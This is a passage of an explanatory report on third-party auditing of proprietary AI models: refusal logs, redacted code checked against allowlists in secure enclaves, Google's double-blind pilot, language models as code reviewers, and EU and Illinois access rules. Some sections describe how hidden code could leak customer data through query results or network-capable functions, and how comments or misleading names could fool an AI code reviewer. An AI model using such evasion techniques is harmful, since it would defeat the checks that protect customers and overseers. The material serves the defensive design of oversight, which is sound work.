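Meta described the partnership differently. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that the company had no authority to restrict their findings. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Meta had supplied virtually all the data the researchers requested and had not tried to influence them. These accounts are mostly compatible with Wagner's. A company can decide which experiments take place without restricting any findings, and researchers may stop requesting data once they believe they can't have it. The participants valued the access, but Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that they warned against future collaborations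 on the same terms.

Clegg also pointed out that the teams had registered their hypotheses and plans in advance, so anyone could check that they had not hidden results. Registration does protect against hidden results, but Meta's researchers had helped to design the studies, and a registered plan might omit ideas that Meta had already ruled out. Heiss and Freiling argue more generally that a registered study can still be biased if industry influenced its questions or data.

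Research on sugary drinks provides some evidence of how large such biases can become. Heiss and Freiling cite a review of studies on sugary drinks, obesity and diabetes, in which most industry-sponsored studies found no effect and nearly all independent ones found a link. This comparison concerns funding rather than vetoes, so it can't be used to estimate how much a developer's veto would change an audit. The comparison was possible only because independent scientists could study sugary drinks without a manufacturer's permission, whereas outsiders need the developer's permission to study a chatbot's private logs.

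### What the auditor can record and publish

An auditor can't force a developer to answer, but she can keep a complete record of what she asked. Such a *refusal log* lists every query she submitted, every reply and every reason. For the insulin audit, part of it might look like this:

| Question | Submitted | Reply | Decision and reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are replies about insulin more dangerous in Spanish? | 1 June | 3 June | Approved | Result received on 3 June |
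| In which weeks? | 4 June | 11 June | Change requested: some weeks have fewer than ten users | Approved by month on 15 June |
| Did the rate fall after customers complained? | 16 June | 2 July | Refused: "privacy" | Auditor asked which line was at fault and got no reply |
| Is there a similar gap for warfarin? | 3 July | None | None | Pending when the audit ended |

The dates of the developer's replies are informative on their own. The developer took two working days to answer the first question, five to answer the second and 12 to answer the third, which was the most awkward. Three replies are too few to establish a pattern, but 40 might be enough. The stated reasons matter too, because an outsider can check an objection such as "fewer than ten users" but not "privacy" on its own. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give approved researchers access to data, but Heiss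 and Freiling cite early findings that many platforms rejected or delayed applications without a clear justification.

Both sides should keep a copy of the log, as they did in the enclave pilot. If each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, neither side can delete a refusal without the other noticing.

When the auditor calculates the range, she should count questions rather than submissions. The second question in the table took two submissions, but she got an answer, so it should not count as a refusal. Otherwise an auditor could make a cooperative developer look secretive by submitting careless code and reporting every objection. She should also leave out any query she withdrew because she accepted the developer's reason, and list it separately.

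The log cannot record questions the auditor decided not to submit. Before first talking to the developer, she can write down everything she would like to know and leave the list with someone outside both organisations. At the end of the audit, she publishes the list and explains what happened to each question. For those she dropped, she should say whether they turned out to be uninteresting or she expected a refusal. She has to write the list early because once she knows what the developer will permit, she may leave questions out without noticing.

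The report itself should present unanswered queries as a limit on its conclusions. Financial auditors already have a convention for this. If a company withholds records that could hide a serious error in one part of its accounts, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion*, which accepts the accounts except for that part. If the missing records could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a *disclaimer of opinion*, which states that she cannot reach a view. The auditor whose three medical queries the developer refused could do the equivalent of the first:

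> We submitted 20 queries. The developer ran 17, and two returned adverse findings. It refused three of our six queries about medical advice, citing privacy each time, and did not propose an alternative. If all 20 had run, between 10% and 25% would have returned adverse findings. We give no opinion on the chatbot's medical advice.

A developer may feel that a statement like this insinuates guilt. The developer is entitled to have its reasons printed in full beside the refusals, so that readers can see whether they are good ones. For example, if it objected to a query that would have sent documents to an outside server, readers can see that the problem was in the auditor's code.

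Before she starts, the auditor needs a written right to publish the developer's refusals and delays. A confidentiality clause that covers "all communications" would also cover the refusals, and once the developer has refused something, it has little reason to renegotiate. She has more leverage before she signs, because she can still decline the job, and a developer that wants an outside audit to show customers or regulators would lose something if she did. If the developer won't let her disclose even the number of refusals, she should decline, because she would be putting her name to a percentage that readers can't interpret.

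## Letting auditors hide part of their code

A developer can single out awkward queries for refusal only if it can recognise them. An auditor can make that harder by hiding the part of her code that shows what she suspects, but the reviewer then needs another assurance that the hidden part is harmless. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues found that existing methods for outside evaluation did too little to protect both sides' secrets, especially the auditor's. Researchers have proposed several ways for a developer to check code without reading all of it, and in 2026 Google took part in a trial of a procedure based on one of them.

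### Redaction with an allowlist

Before two parties compute something together in a secure enclave, both normally read all the code. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. They check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program, and then each sends in their balance.

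Reviewing code doesn't work if the code is itself secret. An auditor's code contains her method, and the developer's *inference code*, the software that runs the model, may contain valuable engineering. Trask and colleagues address this by noting that any program is made of calls to simpler functions, and that the simplest functions, such as adding two lists of numbers, aren't secret. If hidden code calls only functions that can't send data out of the enclave, it can't send data out either.

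An *allowlist* names the functions that hidden code may call. Open-source libraries for machine learning, such as PyTorch, make a good starting point because they keep local calculation largely separate from functions that use a network. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Each side uploads its private assets and its code to the enclave, with the secret parts of the code marked for redaction.
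2. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the redacted parts call only functions on the allowlist.
3. Each side receives the other's code with those parts blanked out, along with the tool's confirmation.
4. Each side approves the code or refuses it.
5. If both approve, the enclave runs the complete code and sends the result to whoever the parties chose when they submitted it.

Trask and colleagues require that the functions in both the developer's and the auditor's hidden code not use the network, and that the auditor's also not leak the developer's intellectual property. Network use is fairly easy to check, since a function either can open a connection or can't. But whether a function leaks a secret depends on what the code applies it to. An average, for example, reveals a user's data if it is taken over a town with only one user. No list of functions can fully prevent leaks, so some of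 the protection has to come from the visible part of the code.

### A query with one hidden function

Take the auditor who suspects that a chatbot gives worse advice about insulin and warfarin in Spanish than in English. She could move everything that reveals this suspicion into one function, `choose`, and redact its contents. The developer would see only this:

```python
def query(log):
    first, second = choose(log)      # contents hidden
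    a = (first.danger_score > 0.8).mean()
    b = (second.danger_score > 0.8).mean()
    return round(a - b, 2)
```

The hidden function is:

```python
def choose(log):
    log = log[log.date >= "2026-03-01"]
    log = log[log.prompt.str.contains("insulin|warfarin")]
    return log[log.language == "es"], log[log.language == "en"]
```

Suppose the allowlist permits comparing values, searching text and selecting rows. The hidden function does nothing else, so the tool confirms that it complies. If the function also sent the log to an outside server, the check would fail.

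The reviewer learns from the visible part that the auditor is comparing two groups of replies, that she counts a reply as dangerous above a score of 0.8, and that she will receive one number. The reviewer does not learn the drugs, the date or the languages. If the developer started with eight equally likely guesses about what the auditor suspects, and the visible code fits all of them, the auditor has disclosed nothing about which guess is right. She would have had to run eight queries to hide her suspicion equally well with decoys.

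Other information could still reveal what she is investigating. A project description that mentions insulin would undo the redaction. If the tool's confirmation named the functions that the hidden code calls, a text search among them could suggest that she is filtering by subject, so the tool should report only whether every call is on the list. The party that runs the enclave may also be able to see how long the query takes, and a search that keeps only a few rows can finish sooner.

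Hidden code is also a risk for the developer, because a dishonest auditor could use a query's result to reveal private information about a customer. Suppose she wants to know whether a particular customer ever asked about an illness. Her hidden function searches that customer's messages. If it finds a mention of the illness, it returns 1,000 dangerous replies as the first group and 1,000 safe ones as the second, so the query returns 1. Otherwise it returns two groups of safe replies, and the query returns 0. The function uses only permitted operations, and a rule against small groups would not stop it.

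But the visible code limits how much she can learn this way. A number between −1 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, has 201 possible values, so one result carries at most

log₂ 201 ≈ 7.65 bits.

Forty such queries could carry 306 bits, or about 38 characters of ordinary text. That is too little to leak the model's weights but more than enough to leak a customer's phone number. The auditor should never hide the last step of a query, because that step sets the size of the result.

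The developer can protect its customers much better by restricting the hidden function. The visible code could pass it one reply at a time, and the function could return only "first group", "second group" or "neither". If it also can't store earlier replies, it can't look up one customer and then change how it sorts everyone else. Each customer then affects only the results for their own replies, and differential privacy can hide that contribution if the query limits how many replies it counts per customer. The auditor could still hide the drugs, date and languages in the insulin query. She would have to show any code that compares replies with one another, for instance to find clusters of similar complaints, because the hidden function would see only one reply at a time.

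An allowlist can also fail if a permitted function does more than its name suggests. In pandas, a popular Python library, the function that reads a table from a file also accepts a web address. Hidden code could put a customer's message into the address, and the request would carry it out of the enclave. The enclave therefore needs to block outgoing connections as well. PySyft's history shows the danger of relying on one safeguard. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security advisory, versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved code inside the server's own process without proper isolation, and without checking it for dangerous operations. If a human reviewer missed something, nothing else was likely to stop it. The Google pilot used a later version, 0.10.

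Redaction also doesn't remove the wait between queries, since every new hidden function needs another check and approval. *INTCC* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that ordinary attestation covers only the software present when an enclave launches, not new commands issued while it is running. The paper proposes to let people work interactively inside an enclave without showing their source code, while proving that their operations comply with agreed rules. If this worked for audits, an auditor could follow up a surprising result immediately.

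### The pilot on a Google model

Google DeepMind announced the double-blind pilot on 27 August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the problem it addresses to a student seeing the exam questions beforehand. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud.

AVERI ran the first of two evaluations and graded the answers. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, supplied the prompts from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even within its own working groups. In the second evaluation, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

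As in the 2024 pilot with Anthropic, the developer could veto the code only before the run began. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the parties approved the code before the encrypted prompts and weights entered the enclave, and that only AVERI could decrypt the results. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The 2024 pilot had used public stand-ins, so this was the first time the method protected real secrets on both sides.

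The pilot is weaker evidence about hidden code. AVERI's prompts were secret, but Trask and colleagues do not report whether AVERI also hid any of its evaluation code. The allowlist check was supposed to protect AVERI, since the model's code handles the prompts and could send them out. But the check did not cover Google's proprietary inference code, which AVERI had agreed to accept without inspecting, so AVERI's protection depended partly on trusting Google and the enclave around the code.

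AVERI also relied on Google's services for the attestation. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact version that ran because building it requires private signing keys. Trask and colleagues plan to work on both problems.

Because the host can switch the enclave off, a developer that hosts it could stop a query it had already approved. It wouldn't see the result first, so it couldn't block only the damaging answers, as it can with result review. But it could stop the run after having second thoughts about the visible code, then blame a technical fault. An auditor can protect herself by hosting the enclave, although the company that owns the data centre can still cut the power. In the pilot, that company was Google. The agreement should entitle the auditor to repeat any run that stops early. If the developer doesn't allow a repeat, she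 should count the query as unanswered.

Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computation. Citing NVIDIA, they put the slowdown from the enclave at under 5%. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer of OpenMined's software, reports a similar conclusion from interviews and workshops between 2021 and 2023. One prototype let each organisation vote "yay" or "nay" on a proposed computation. Even when the security worked, people struggled to interpret its guarantees and to work out how the agreed policies applied. Redaction gives reviewers less code to read, but the parties also have to negotiate an allowlist.

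Trask and colleagues publish no safety scores and don't say how many prompts AVERI ran, so readers can learn about the procedure from the pilot but not about Gemini. All 30 authors are from Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons or the Singapore AI Safety Institute, and half list Google as an employer. OpenMined also credits Google with early funding for PySyft. The paper describes its limits openly, but no independent party has tried to get harmful code past the allowlist, and nobody has reported how often the tool rejects legitimate code.

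### Keeping all the code from the developer

In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer has no part in reviewing the audit code. The auditor agrees on the code and test data with a regulator, encrypts both and loads them into an enclave. The developer loads its encrypted model. The code produces a single aggregated result and runs in a sandbox so that it can't tamper with the enclave's software. The enclave signs a record that links this result to the fingerprints of the model, code and data, and publishes the record in a public log.

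The developer can refuse to load its model, but it never sees the auditor's queries, so it can't object to a particular one. It also can't withhold the result. It relies on the sandbox, the limited size of the result and the regulator's review of the code to protect its secrets. If the regulator misses something, the result could still reveal a secret, so the parties should agree in advance on how many digits it will have. Many investigations also need more than a single figure. The auditor who wants to know when the insulin problem began, for example, needs a figure for each month.

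This design also guards against model substitution, which code review can't do. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the enclave checks that the model's fingerprint matches that of the audited model and attaches proof of the match to each reply.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors, not graphics chips. They sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks to Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They expect enclaves on graphics chips to bring the overhead down to about five times the normal cost.

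Compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter so that it would fit into memory affected what the audit measured. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%. The rates of toxic replies were closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%. The enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two have the same faults.

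The participants also have to trust Amazon's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' chips, so that readers can rely on whichever attestation they trust. But the secrets would then be in several enclaves, and breaking one would be enough to expose them.

Cryptography could in principle hide secrets without trusted hardware. In *multi-party computation*, several parties calculate a result together from scrambled pieces of their data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training even a small eight-layer image model this way, with protection against cheating, could require the parties to exchange 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of about $450,000 in network fees. Their own method, ZKAUDIT, uses zero-knowledge proofs.

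In ZKAUDIT, the developer reads the auditor's whole function, so a harmful function would have to get past that review. The method is more likely to fail by excluding legitimate audits, because proofs are slow to produce. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second.

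### A language model as the reviewer

An allowlist limits what hidden code can do, but the developer still can't tell what the code is for. In the insulin example, the reviewer can't check whether `choose` selects medical advice, as the agreed scope requires, or customers' complaints about the company. Somebody has to read the hidden part to check this.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model to check secret code for people who must rely on an enclave running someone else's code. The person relying on the enclave writes down their concerns with help from the attestation provider, and a public model checks the code against them. A developer could use the same method to check whether the auditor's hidden function selects anything other than medical advice, without seeing the code. Shumailov and colleagues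 call this a "soft guarantee" because it depends on the model's judgement.

They tested the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on checking solutions to a puzzle rather than on checking code. The puzzle is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. They generated 1,000 random networks and asked the model whether proposed colourings were correct. Its answers were right 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were correct, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones.

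A code reviewer with these error rates would block 86 of every 100 legitimate queries. It would also let through about eight of every 100 harmful ones, since the three figures together imply that Gemini 1.5 Flash approved about 8% of the incorrect colourings. If five such reviewers erred independently, a majority vote among them would approve only about 0.5% of harmful queries, but also only about 2% of legitimate ones. Current models would presumably do far better than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which dates from 2024. Shumailov and colleagues also noticed that Gemini was more often right when it wrote a program to check the colouring, which suggests combining a model with conventional tools such as an allowlist.

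Better models will not eliminate deliberate deception. An auditor could claim in a comment in her hidden code that the security team has already cleared it, or give a function a misleading name. If the reviewing model is public, she can try different versions on her own computer until one passes. A secret model would make this harder, but she would have to trust that it didn't favour the developer. Shumailov and colleagues recognise that full attestation in practice requires an open model, and that an open model makes such attacks easier to prepare.

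The parties could make deception harder by removing comments and replacing the names of functions and variables before the model reads the code. They could also record every failed attempt, so that a long series of nearly identical submissions would be noticed. The model should be able to answer only "pass" or "fail", since a written explanation might reveal the hidden code.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about private software projects. In one test, the model confirmed that a project contained build scripts and a folder of experiments, but found no folder of tests, although the project's description mentioned one. The system's auditor still relies on outside services to run the language model, so using it for a secret query would require trusting those services too, until AI companies offer their models inside enclaves.

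A language model can also carry out the audit itself. In another of Shumailov and colleagues' examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely. The two sides agree on a model and a question, and the model reads the company's private code and can answer only yes or no. This protects the company's secrets very well, but it doesn't hide what the regulator suspects, because the company has approved the question.

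For more complicated audits, both sides could sign a written plan before the enclave starts, listing each question, piece of code and permitted output. The model will sometimes be wrong, so the plan would need to let the developer submit more evidence to the model inside the enclave. Publishing the number of these attempts would show whether the developer had corrected a real mistake or kept rewording its evidence until the answer changed.

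### A fixed menu of operations inside the model

Some audits have to look inside a model because testing its answers may not reveal hidden abilities or dangerous knowledge its developer tried to remove. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internal workings to uncover such risks. Developers are reluctant to allow this because it could expose their trade secrets.

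Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels where Farrell works, has designed a system that gives auditors a set menu of operations on a model in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four:

- recording *activations*, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a prompt;
- *steering*, or changing those numbers to see how the model's behaviour changes;
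- tracking which of a model's specialised sub-networks handle a prompt;
- measuring how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

The system also monitors and restricts what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a matching design. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for use, but the part that gives auditors access to the model's internals still has to be built and tested.

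McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used, so this is a vendor's account. They report testing GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics chips. With the measuring tools attached, the model took about 33% longer to run inside an enclave than outside one. Without the tools, it took only about 7% longer. Normally the graphics chip replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each new token. The tools can't access the steps within a replay, so they make the main processor send each instruction separately, and the enclave has to encrypt that traffic. The result suggests that this kind of access is feasible on a large model, but it isn't evidence that the output controls would stop someone from extracting secrets.

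Those controls are difficult to get right because even a single list of activations can reveal the size of a model's hidden dimension. A list taken between the model's layers usually has one number for each unit of that dimension, so an auditor could find the size by counting, whereas Carlini and colleagues spent $200 or more to work it out for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The enclave should therefore release a conclusion drawn from the activations, such as how well they predict whether the model will refuse a question, rather than the activations themselves.

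A set menu also has the same main weakness as a fixed API, even though it gives auditors much deeper access to the model. An auditor who invents a new way to detect hidden abilities has to wait for someone to add it. She can keep her prompts secret, but her choice of operations can reveal to the developer what kind of fault she is looking for.

| Method | What the developer sees of the auditor's code | Who can stop the audit | How harmful code could pass | How it could block legitimate code |
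|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction (Trask and colleagues) | The visible part | Either side, or the host | The result carries a secret, or a listed function uses the network | A necessary function is not on the list |
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | Nothing | The regulator, or the developer by withholding its model | The regulator misses it and the result carries a secret | The answer does not fit into one figure |
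| ZKAUDIT (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues) | All of it | The developer | The developer misses it | The proof costs too much |
| Model as reviewer (Shumailov and colleagues) | The visible part | Either side, if the model reports a problem | The code deceives the model | The model misjudges it |
| Set menu (Pour Demain) | The operations she uses | The developer | Several permitted outputs together reveal a secret | The operation is not on the menu |

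Most of these methods are designs or early prototypes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that have been implemented. Of the methods in the table, redaction gives the auditor the most freedom to write her own code without showing the developer what she suspects, though how much freedom depends on the allowlist.

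### Who writes the allowlist

A short allowlist can block a surprising number of queries. Suppose a typical query needs ten different functions in its hidden part, and the list covers 95% of the functions that auditors need. If each function has an independent 95% chance of being on the list, the chance that all ten are there is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Two in five queries would fail the check. With a list that covers 99%, about one in ten would fail. Failures would be more common when an auditor follows up something unexpected, because such queries are more likely than routine ones to need an unusual function.

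When the check fails, the auditor can still submit the query with that part of the code visible. If the list lacks a function she needs, she must therefore either reveal her method or give up the question. A developer that writes the list can use this to recover much of its old power. If it leaves out text search, for example, the insulin auditor has to show her search terms, and the developer can then refuse the query in the usual way. The developer never has to refuse a query for being hidden, and the log will record only that the code used an unlisted function.

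A developer can have good reasons to exclude a function from the list of allowed functions, since it knows its own systems best and an auditor who wrote the list alone might include something that leaks data. The parties could start with the functions that a widely used library provides for local calculation, and let the developer remove any that it can show to be unsafe. Its reason should concern what the function can do, such as open a file or contact a server, and not what an auditor might use it for. An outside programmer can check a reason like "This function accepts web addresses." If a safe version of the function exists, the developer should offer it.

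The parties should agree on the list before the developer knows the subject of the audit. A company that expects questions about Spanish-language advice could find a technical reason to exclude the functions that compare languages. Using the same list for every auditor would make it even harder to tailor the list to one audit. Publishing the list lets others test it, for instance by running code from earlier audits through the check and counting how many queries would have passed. An auditor could also test her draft queries on her own computer before she signs the agreement.

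The auditor should also record each time a gap in the list made her reveal code or drop a question, and publish the total with her count of refusals. If the same function is repeatedly missing, the parties have evidence that they should add it to the list.

Even if the list allows many functions, the developer can still refuse queries, because both sides must approve the visible code. It could reject every query that contains a redaction. To prevent this, the agreement could require the developer to approve any query whose hidden part passes the check and whose visible part keeps the result within the agreed size and privacy limits. The agreement should also fix the version of every library on the list, because an update could add a network feature to a previously safe function, or rename one the auditor needs, which would then fail the check.

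## Giving the decision to a neutral arbiter or a public authority

If an agreement obliges the developer to approve safe queries, someone else has to decide which ones are safe. The parties can appoint an *arbiter*, a third party that decides whether a disputed query may run. Alternatively, a law can give a public authority the right to demand access.

### A neutral reader of the code

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation, checks it and tells each side what it needs to know. In the insulin audit, the intermediary would read the hidden function and confirm to the developer that it selects only replies about medical advice, as the written scope requires. This needs no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, which Bucknall and colleagues expect to be politically difficult. Both sides also have to find an intermediary they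 consider trustworthy and unbiased.

OpenMined considers trusted intermediaries "all but impractical", although it accepts that some exist. Its example is a researcher who wants to combine data from a bank and a hospital. An organisation that knows enough about both industries to judge which uses of the data are appropriate probably works in one of them, and so has a conflict of interest. Each additional party makes a neutral expert harder to find. OpenMined prefers to use a secure enclave as the intermediary, with every party keeping a veto over the use of its own information. This removes the need for a trustworthy host, but it doesn't help an auditor who is blocked by a developer's veto.

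OpenMined's objection was to an intermediary that would hold everyone's data. Part of it doesn't apply to an arbiter of audit code, who has to read only the code and usually has only two parties to satisfy. It would still be a problem to find an arbiter who is both expert and neutral. Someone who can tell whether a list of activations reveals a model's architecture has probably worked for an AI developer or may want to, and a career auditor may be judging a friend's code.

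Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint a neutral expert. The judge can ask both sides for nominations, and in most civil cases the two sides pay the expert in proportions the judge sets. An audit agreement could copy both features, but not each side's right to see the expert's findings and question the expert about them, because the developer could then ask the expert what the auditor was looking for.

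A large developer may need an arbiter for dozens of audits, while an auditor may need one only once. An arbiter who relied on the developer for future work would have a reason to please it. A fixed fee, split equally between the developer and the auditor and paid whatever the arbiter decides, would reduce this pressure. The fee need not be large. An arbiter who charged $500 an hour and worked at the enclave pilot's pace of 28 minutes per query would review 40 queries for about $9,300.

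### Telling the developer only "safe" or "unsafe"

Suppose the arbiter reads the insulin query and tells the developer only that it is safe. The verdict reveals nothing about drugs, dates or languages. But if the developer then runs the query on an ordinary server, the developer can read the code anyway. The query therefore has to run in an enclave or on a computer that the arbiter controls. OpenMined's objection applies to the second option, because the arbiter would then hold the developer's data.

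If the parties use an enclave, they can load a rule that lets a query run only after the auditor and either the developer or the arbiter have signed it. The auditor still needs the right to repeat any run that the host stops early.

An "unsafe" verdict can reveal more than it seems to. Suppose the developer considers eight suspicions equally likely, one of which is bad medical advice. Medical queries are more likely to expose sensitive messages, so the arbiter rejects 30% of them and only 5% of the others. After one rejection, the probability that the auditor is investigating medical advice rises from 12.5% to

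0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 7 × 0.05) ≈ 46%.

The arbiter can prevent this by sending rejections only to the auditor, since the developer doesn't need to know about a query that will never run.

A developer that hears only "safe" can't tell when the arbiter has made a mistake. It could test the arbiter by secretly submitting harmful queries. If the arbiter approves one harmful query in ten, 20 such tests have an 88% chance of exposing at least one mistake. The auditor can secretly submit harmless queries to check whether the arbiter is too strict. Both sides could adapt published queries from earlier audits so that the arbiter can't easily recognise the tests.

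To judge whether the auditor's code is safe to run, the arbiter needs to know what the developer considers secret, so it ends up with confidential information from both sides. If the auditor's question leaks, she can replace it, though the developer may already have changed its model. The developer can't undo the leak of a secret training method. The arbiter should therefore read everything on a terminal that doesn't allow copying, and the contract should set the damages for a leak.

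The agreement can also provide for honest mistakes by the arbiter. It can cap the size of results, which limits how much information a harmful query can extract if the arbiter approves it. If the arbiter rejects a harmless query, the auditor can ask for a second reader, and count the query as unanswered if it still isn't approved.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

A developer can avoid approving queries one by one by letting evaluators work alongside its staff. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, mentions a proposal by ARC (now METR) to copy the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city.

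Two and a half years later, METR got such an arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and that OpenAI has promised a similar approach.

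Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, which UA.News says include customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material, so readers learn that something is missing and whether METR accepts the reason.

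Those terms belong to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations, and Anthropic keeps a full veto over publication of their results. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. NDTV reports that Anthropic told SecureBio it might later get more access and wider publication rights. Evaluators that hope to move up a tier have a reason to accommodate Anthropic.

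Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. It says they shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That guards against the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company can still prefer evaluators whose methods it is comfortable with. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Evaluators negotiating with any laboratory could start from that list.

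An embedded team can't replace remote queries. METR can't access customer data or model architecture, which limits the damage if someone on the team leaks but also means METR couldn't run the insulin query on customers' conversations. Working on company hardware also makes it hard for a team to hide what it is investigating, since whoever administers a computer can usually see what runs on it. A team that wants to keep its suspicions private needs a written agreement on monitoring.

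### The European Commission's right of access

A company can end a voluntary arrangement, but it can't opt out of the EU's AI Act if it sells its models in Europe. *Article 92* of the Act covers evaluations of general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, may evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents aren't enough. The provider must give access or face a fine.

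The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand source code, model weights, access to the machines that host the model, the ability to change the system's state during a test, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set a minimum speed for the model's responses, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow to use.

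The regulation gives the provider no right to review or veto the evaluators' code. The Commission may also require the provider to turn off any logging that would record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. In principle, evaluators with these powers can therefore keep their methods from the provider.

The provider still gets some warning. A request for access must state its purpose and reasons, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. A request that named particular biological agents would reveal what the Commission suspected before any logging was switched off. The Commission could state a broader purpose, such as investigating biological risks. But the regulation requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and a vague purpose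 makes that harder to judge.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and recruits them through its own calls and procurement rules. To judge an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but these links don't automatically disqualify anyone. This makes experts easier to find, but creates some risk that they won't be neutral.

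A provider can object to an expert but can't veto one. The Commission may end the appointment if the provider's objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. It may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information, though this doesn't undo a leak. The provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

The regulation's procedure for sharing confidential evidence would also work in a voluntary audit. A provider that faces a fine may see the Commission's evidence, but only named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the unredacted documents. The provider hires these advisers, but they may not be its employees or pass on what they read. A developer could likewise hire an outside programmer to read the auditor's code and report only whether it was safe. The developer would have less reason to doubt this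 reviewer than a neutral arbiter, because the reviewer would work for the developer. The auditor would have to rely on the confidentiality terms, and would still want an arbiter for disputed refusals.

Only the Commission can use these powers. A university researcher with her own question has to interest the Commission in it or, if the question concerns a large platform, use the EU's separate procedure for platform data.

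### Two American approaches

Illinois requires audits but lets the developer choose the auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* describes it as the first in any US state to require independent safety audits of the most powerful AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is officially titled, requires annual audits from 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

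The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, such as publishing and following a plan for catastrophic risks. She is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for that task. In return, the developer may impose security protocols, such as on-site review, confidentiality terms and bans on copying or taking notes.

The audit provisions don't mention code an auditor might want to run. A developer could argue that reading the auditor's code first is another security protocol, since the Act's list of examples is open-ended. The auditor could answer that a protocol may govern how she works but may not deprive her of material she needs. The provisions name nobody to settle this dispute, so the auditor should settle it in her contract.

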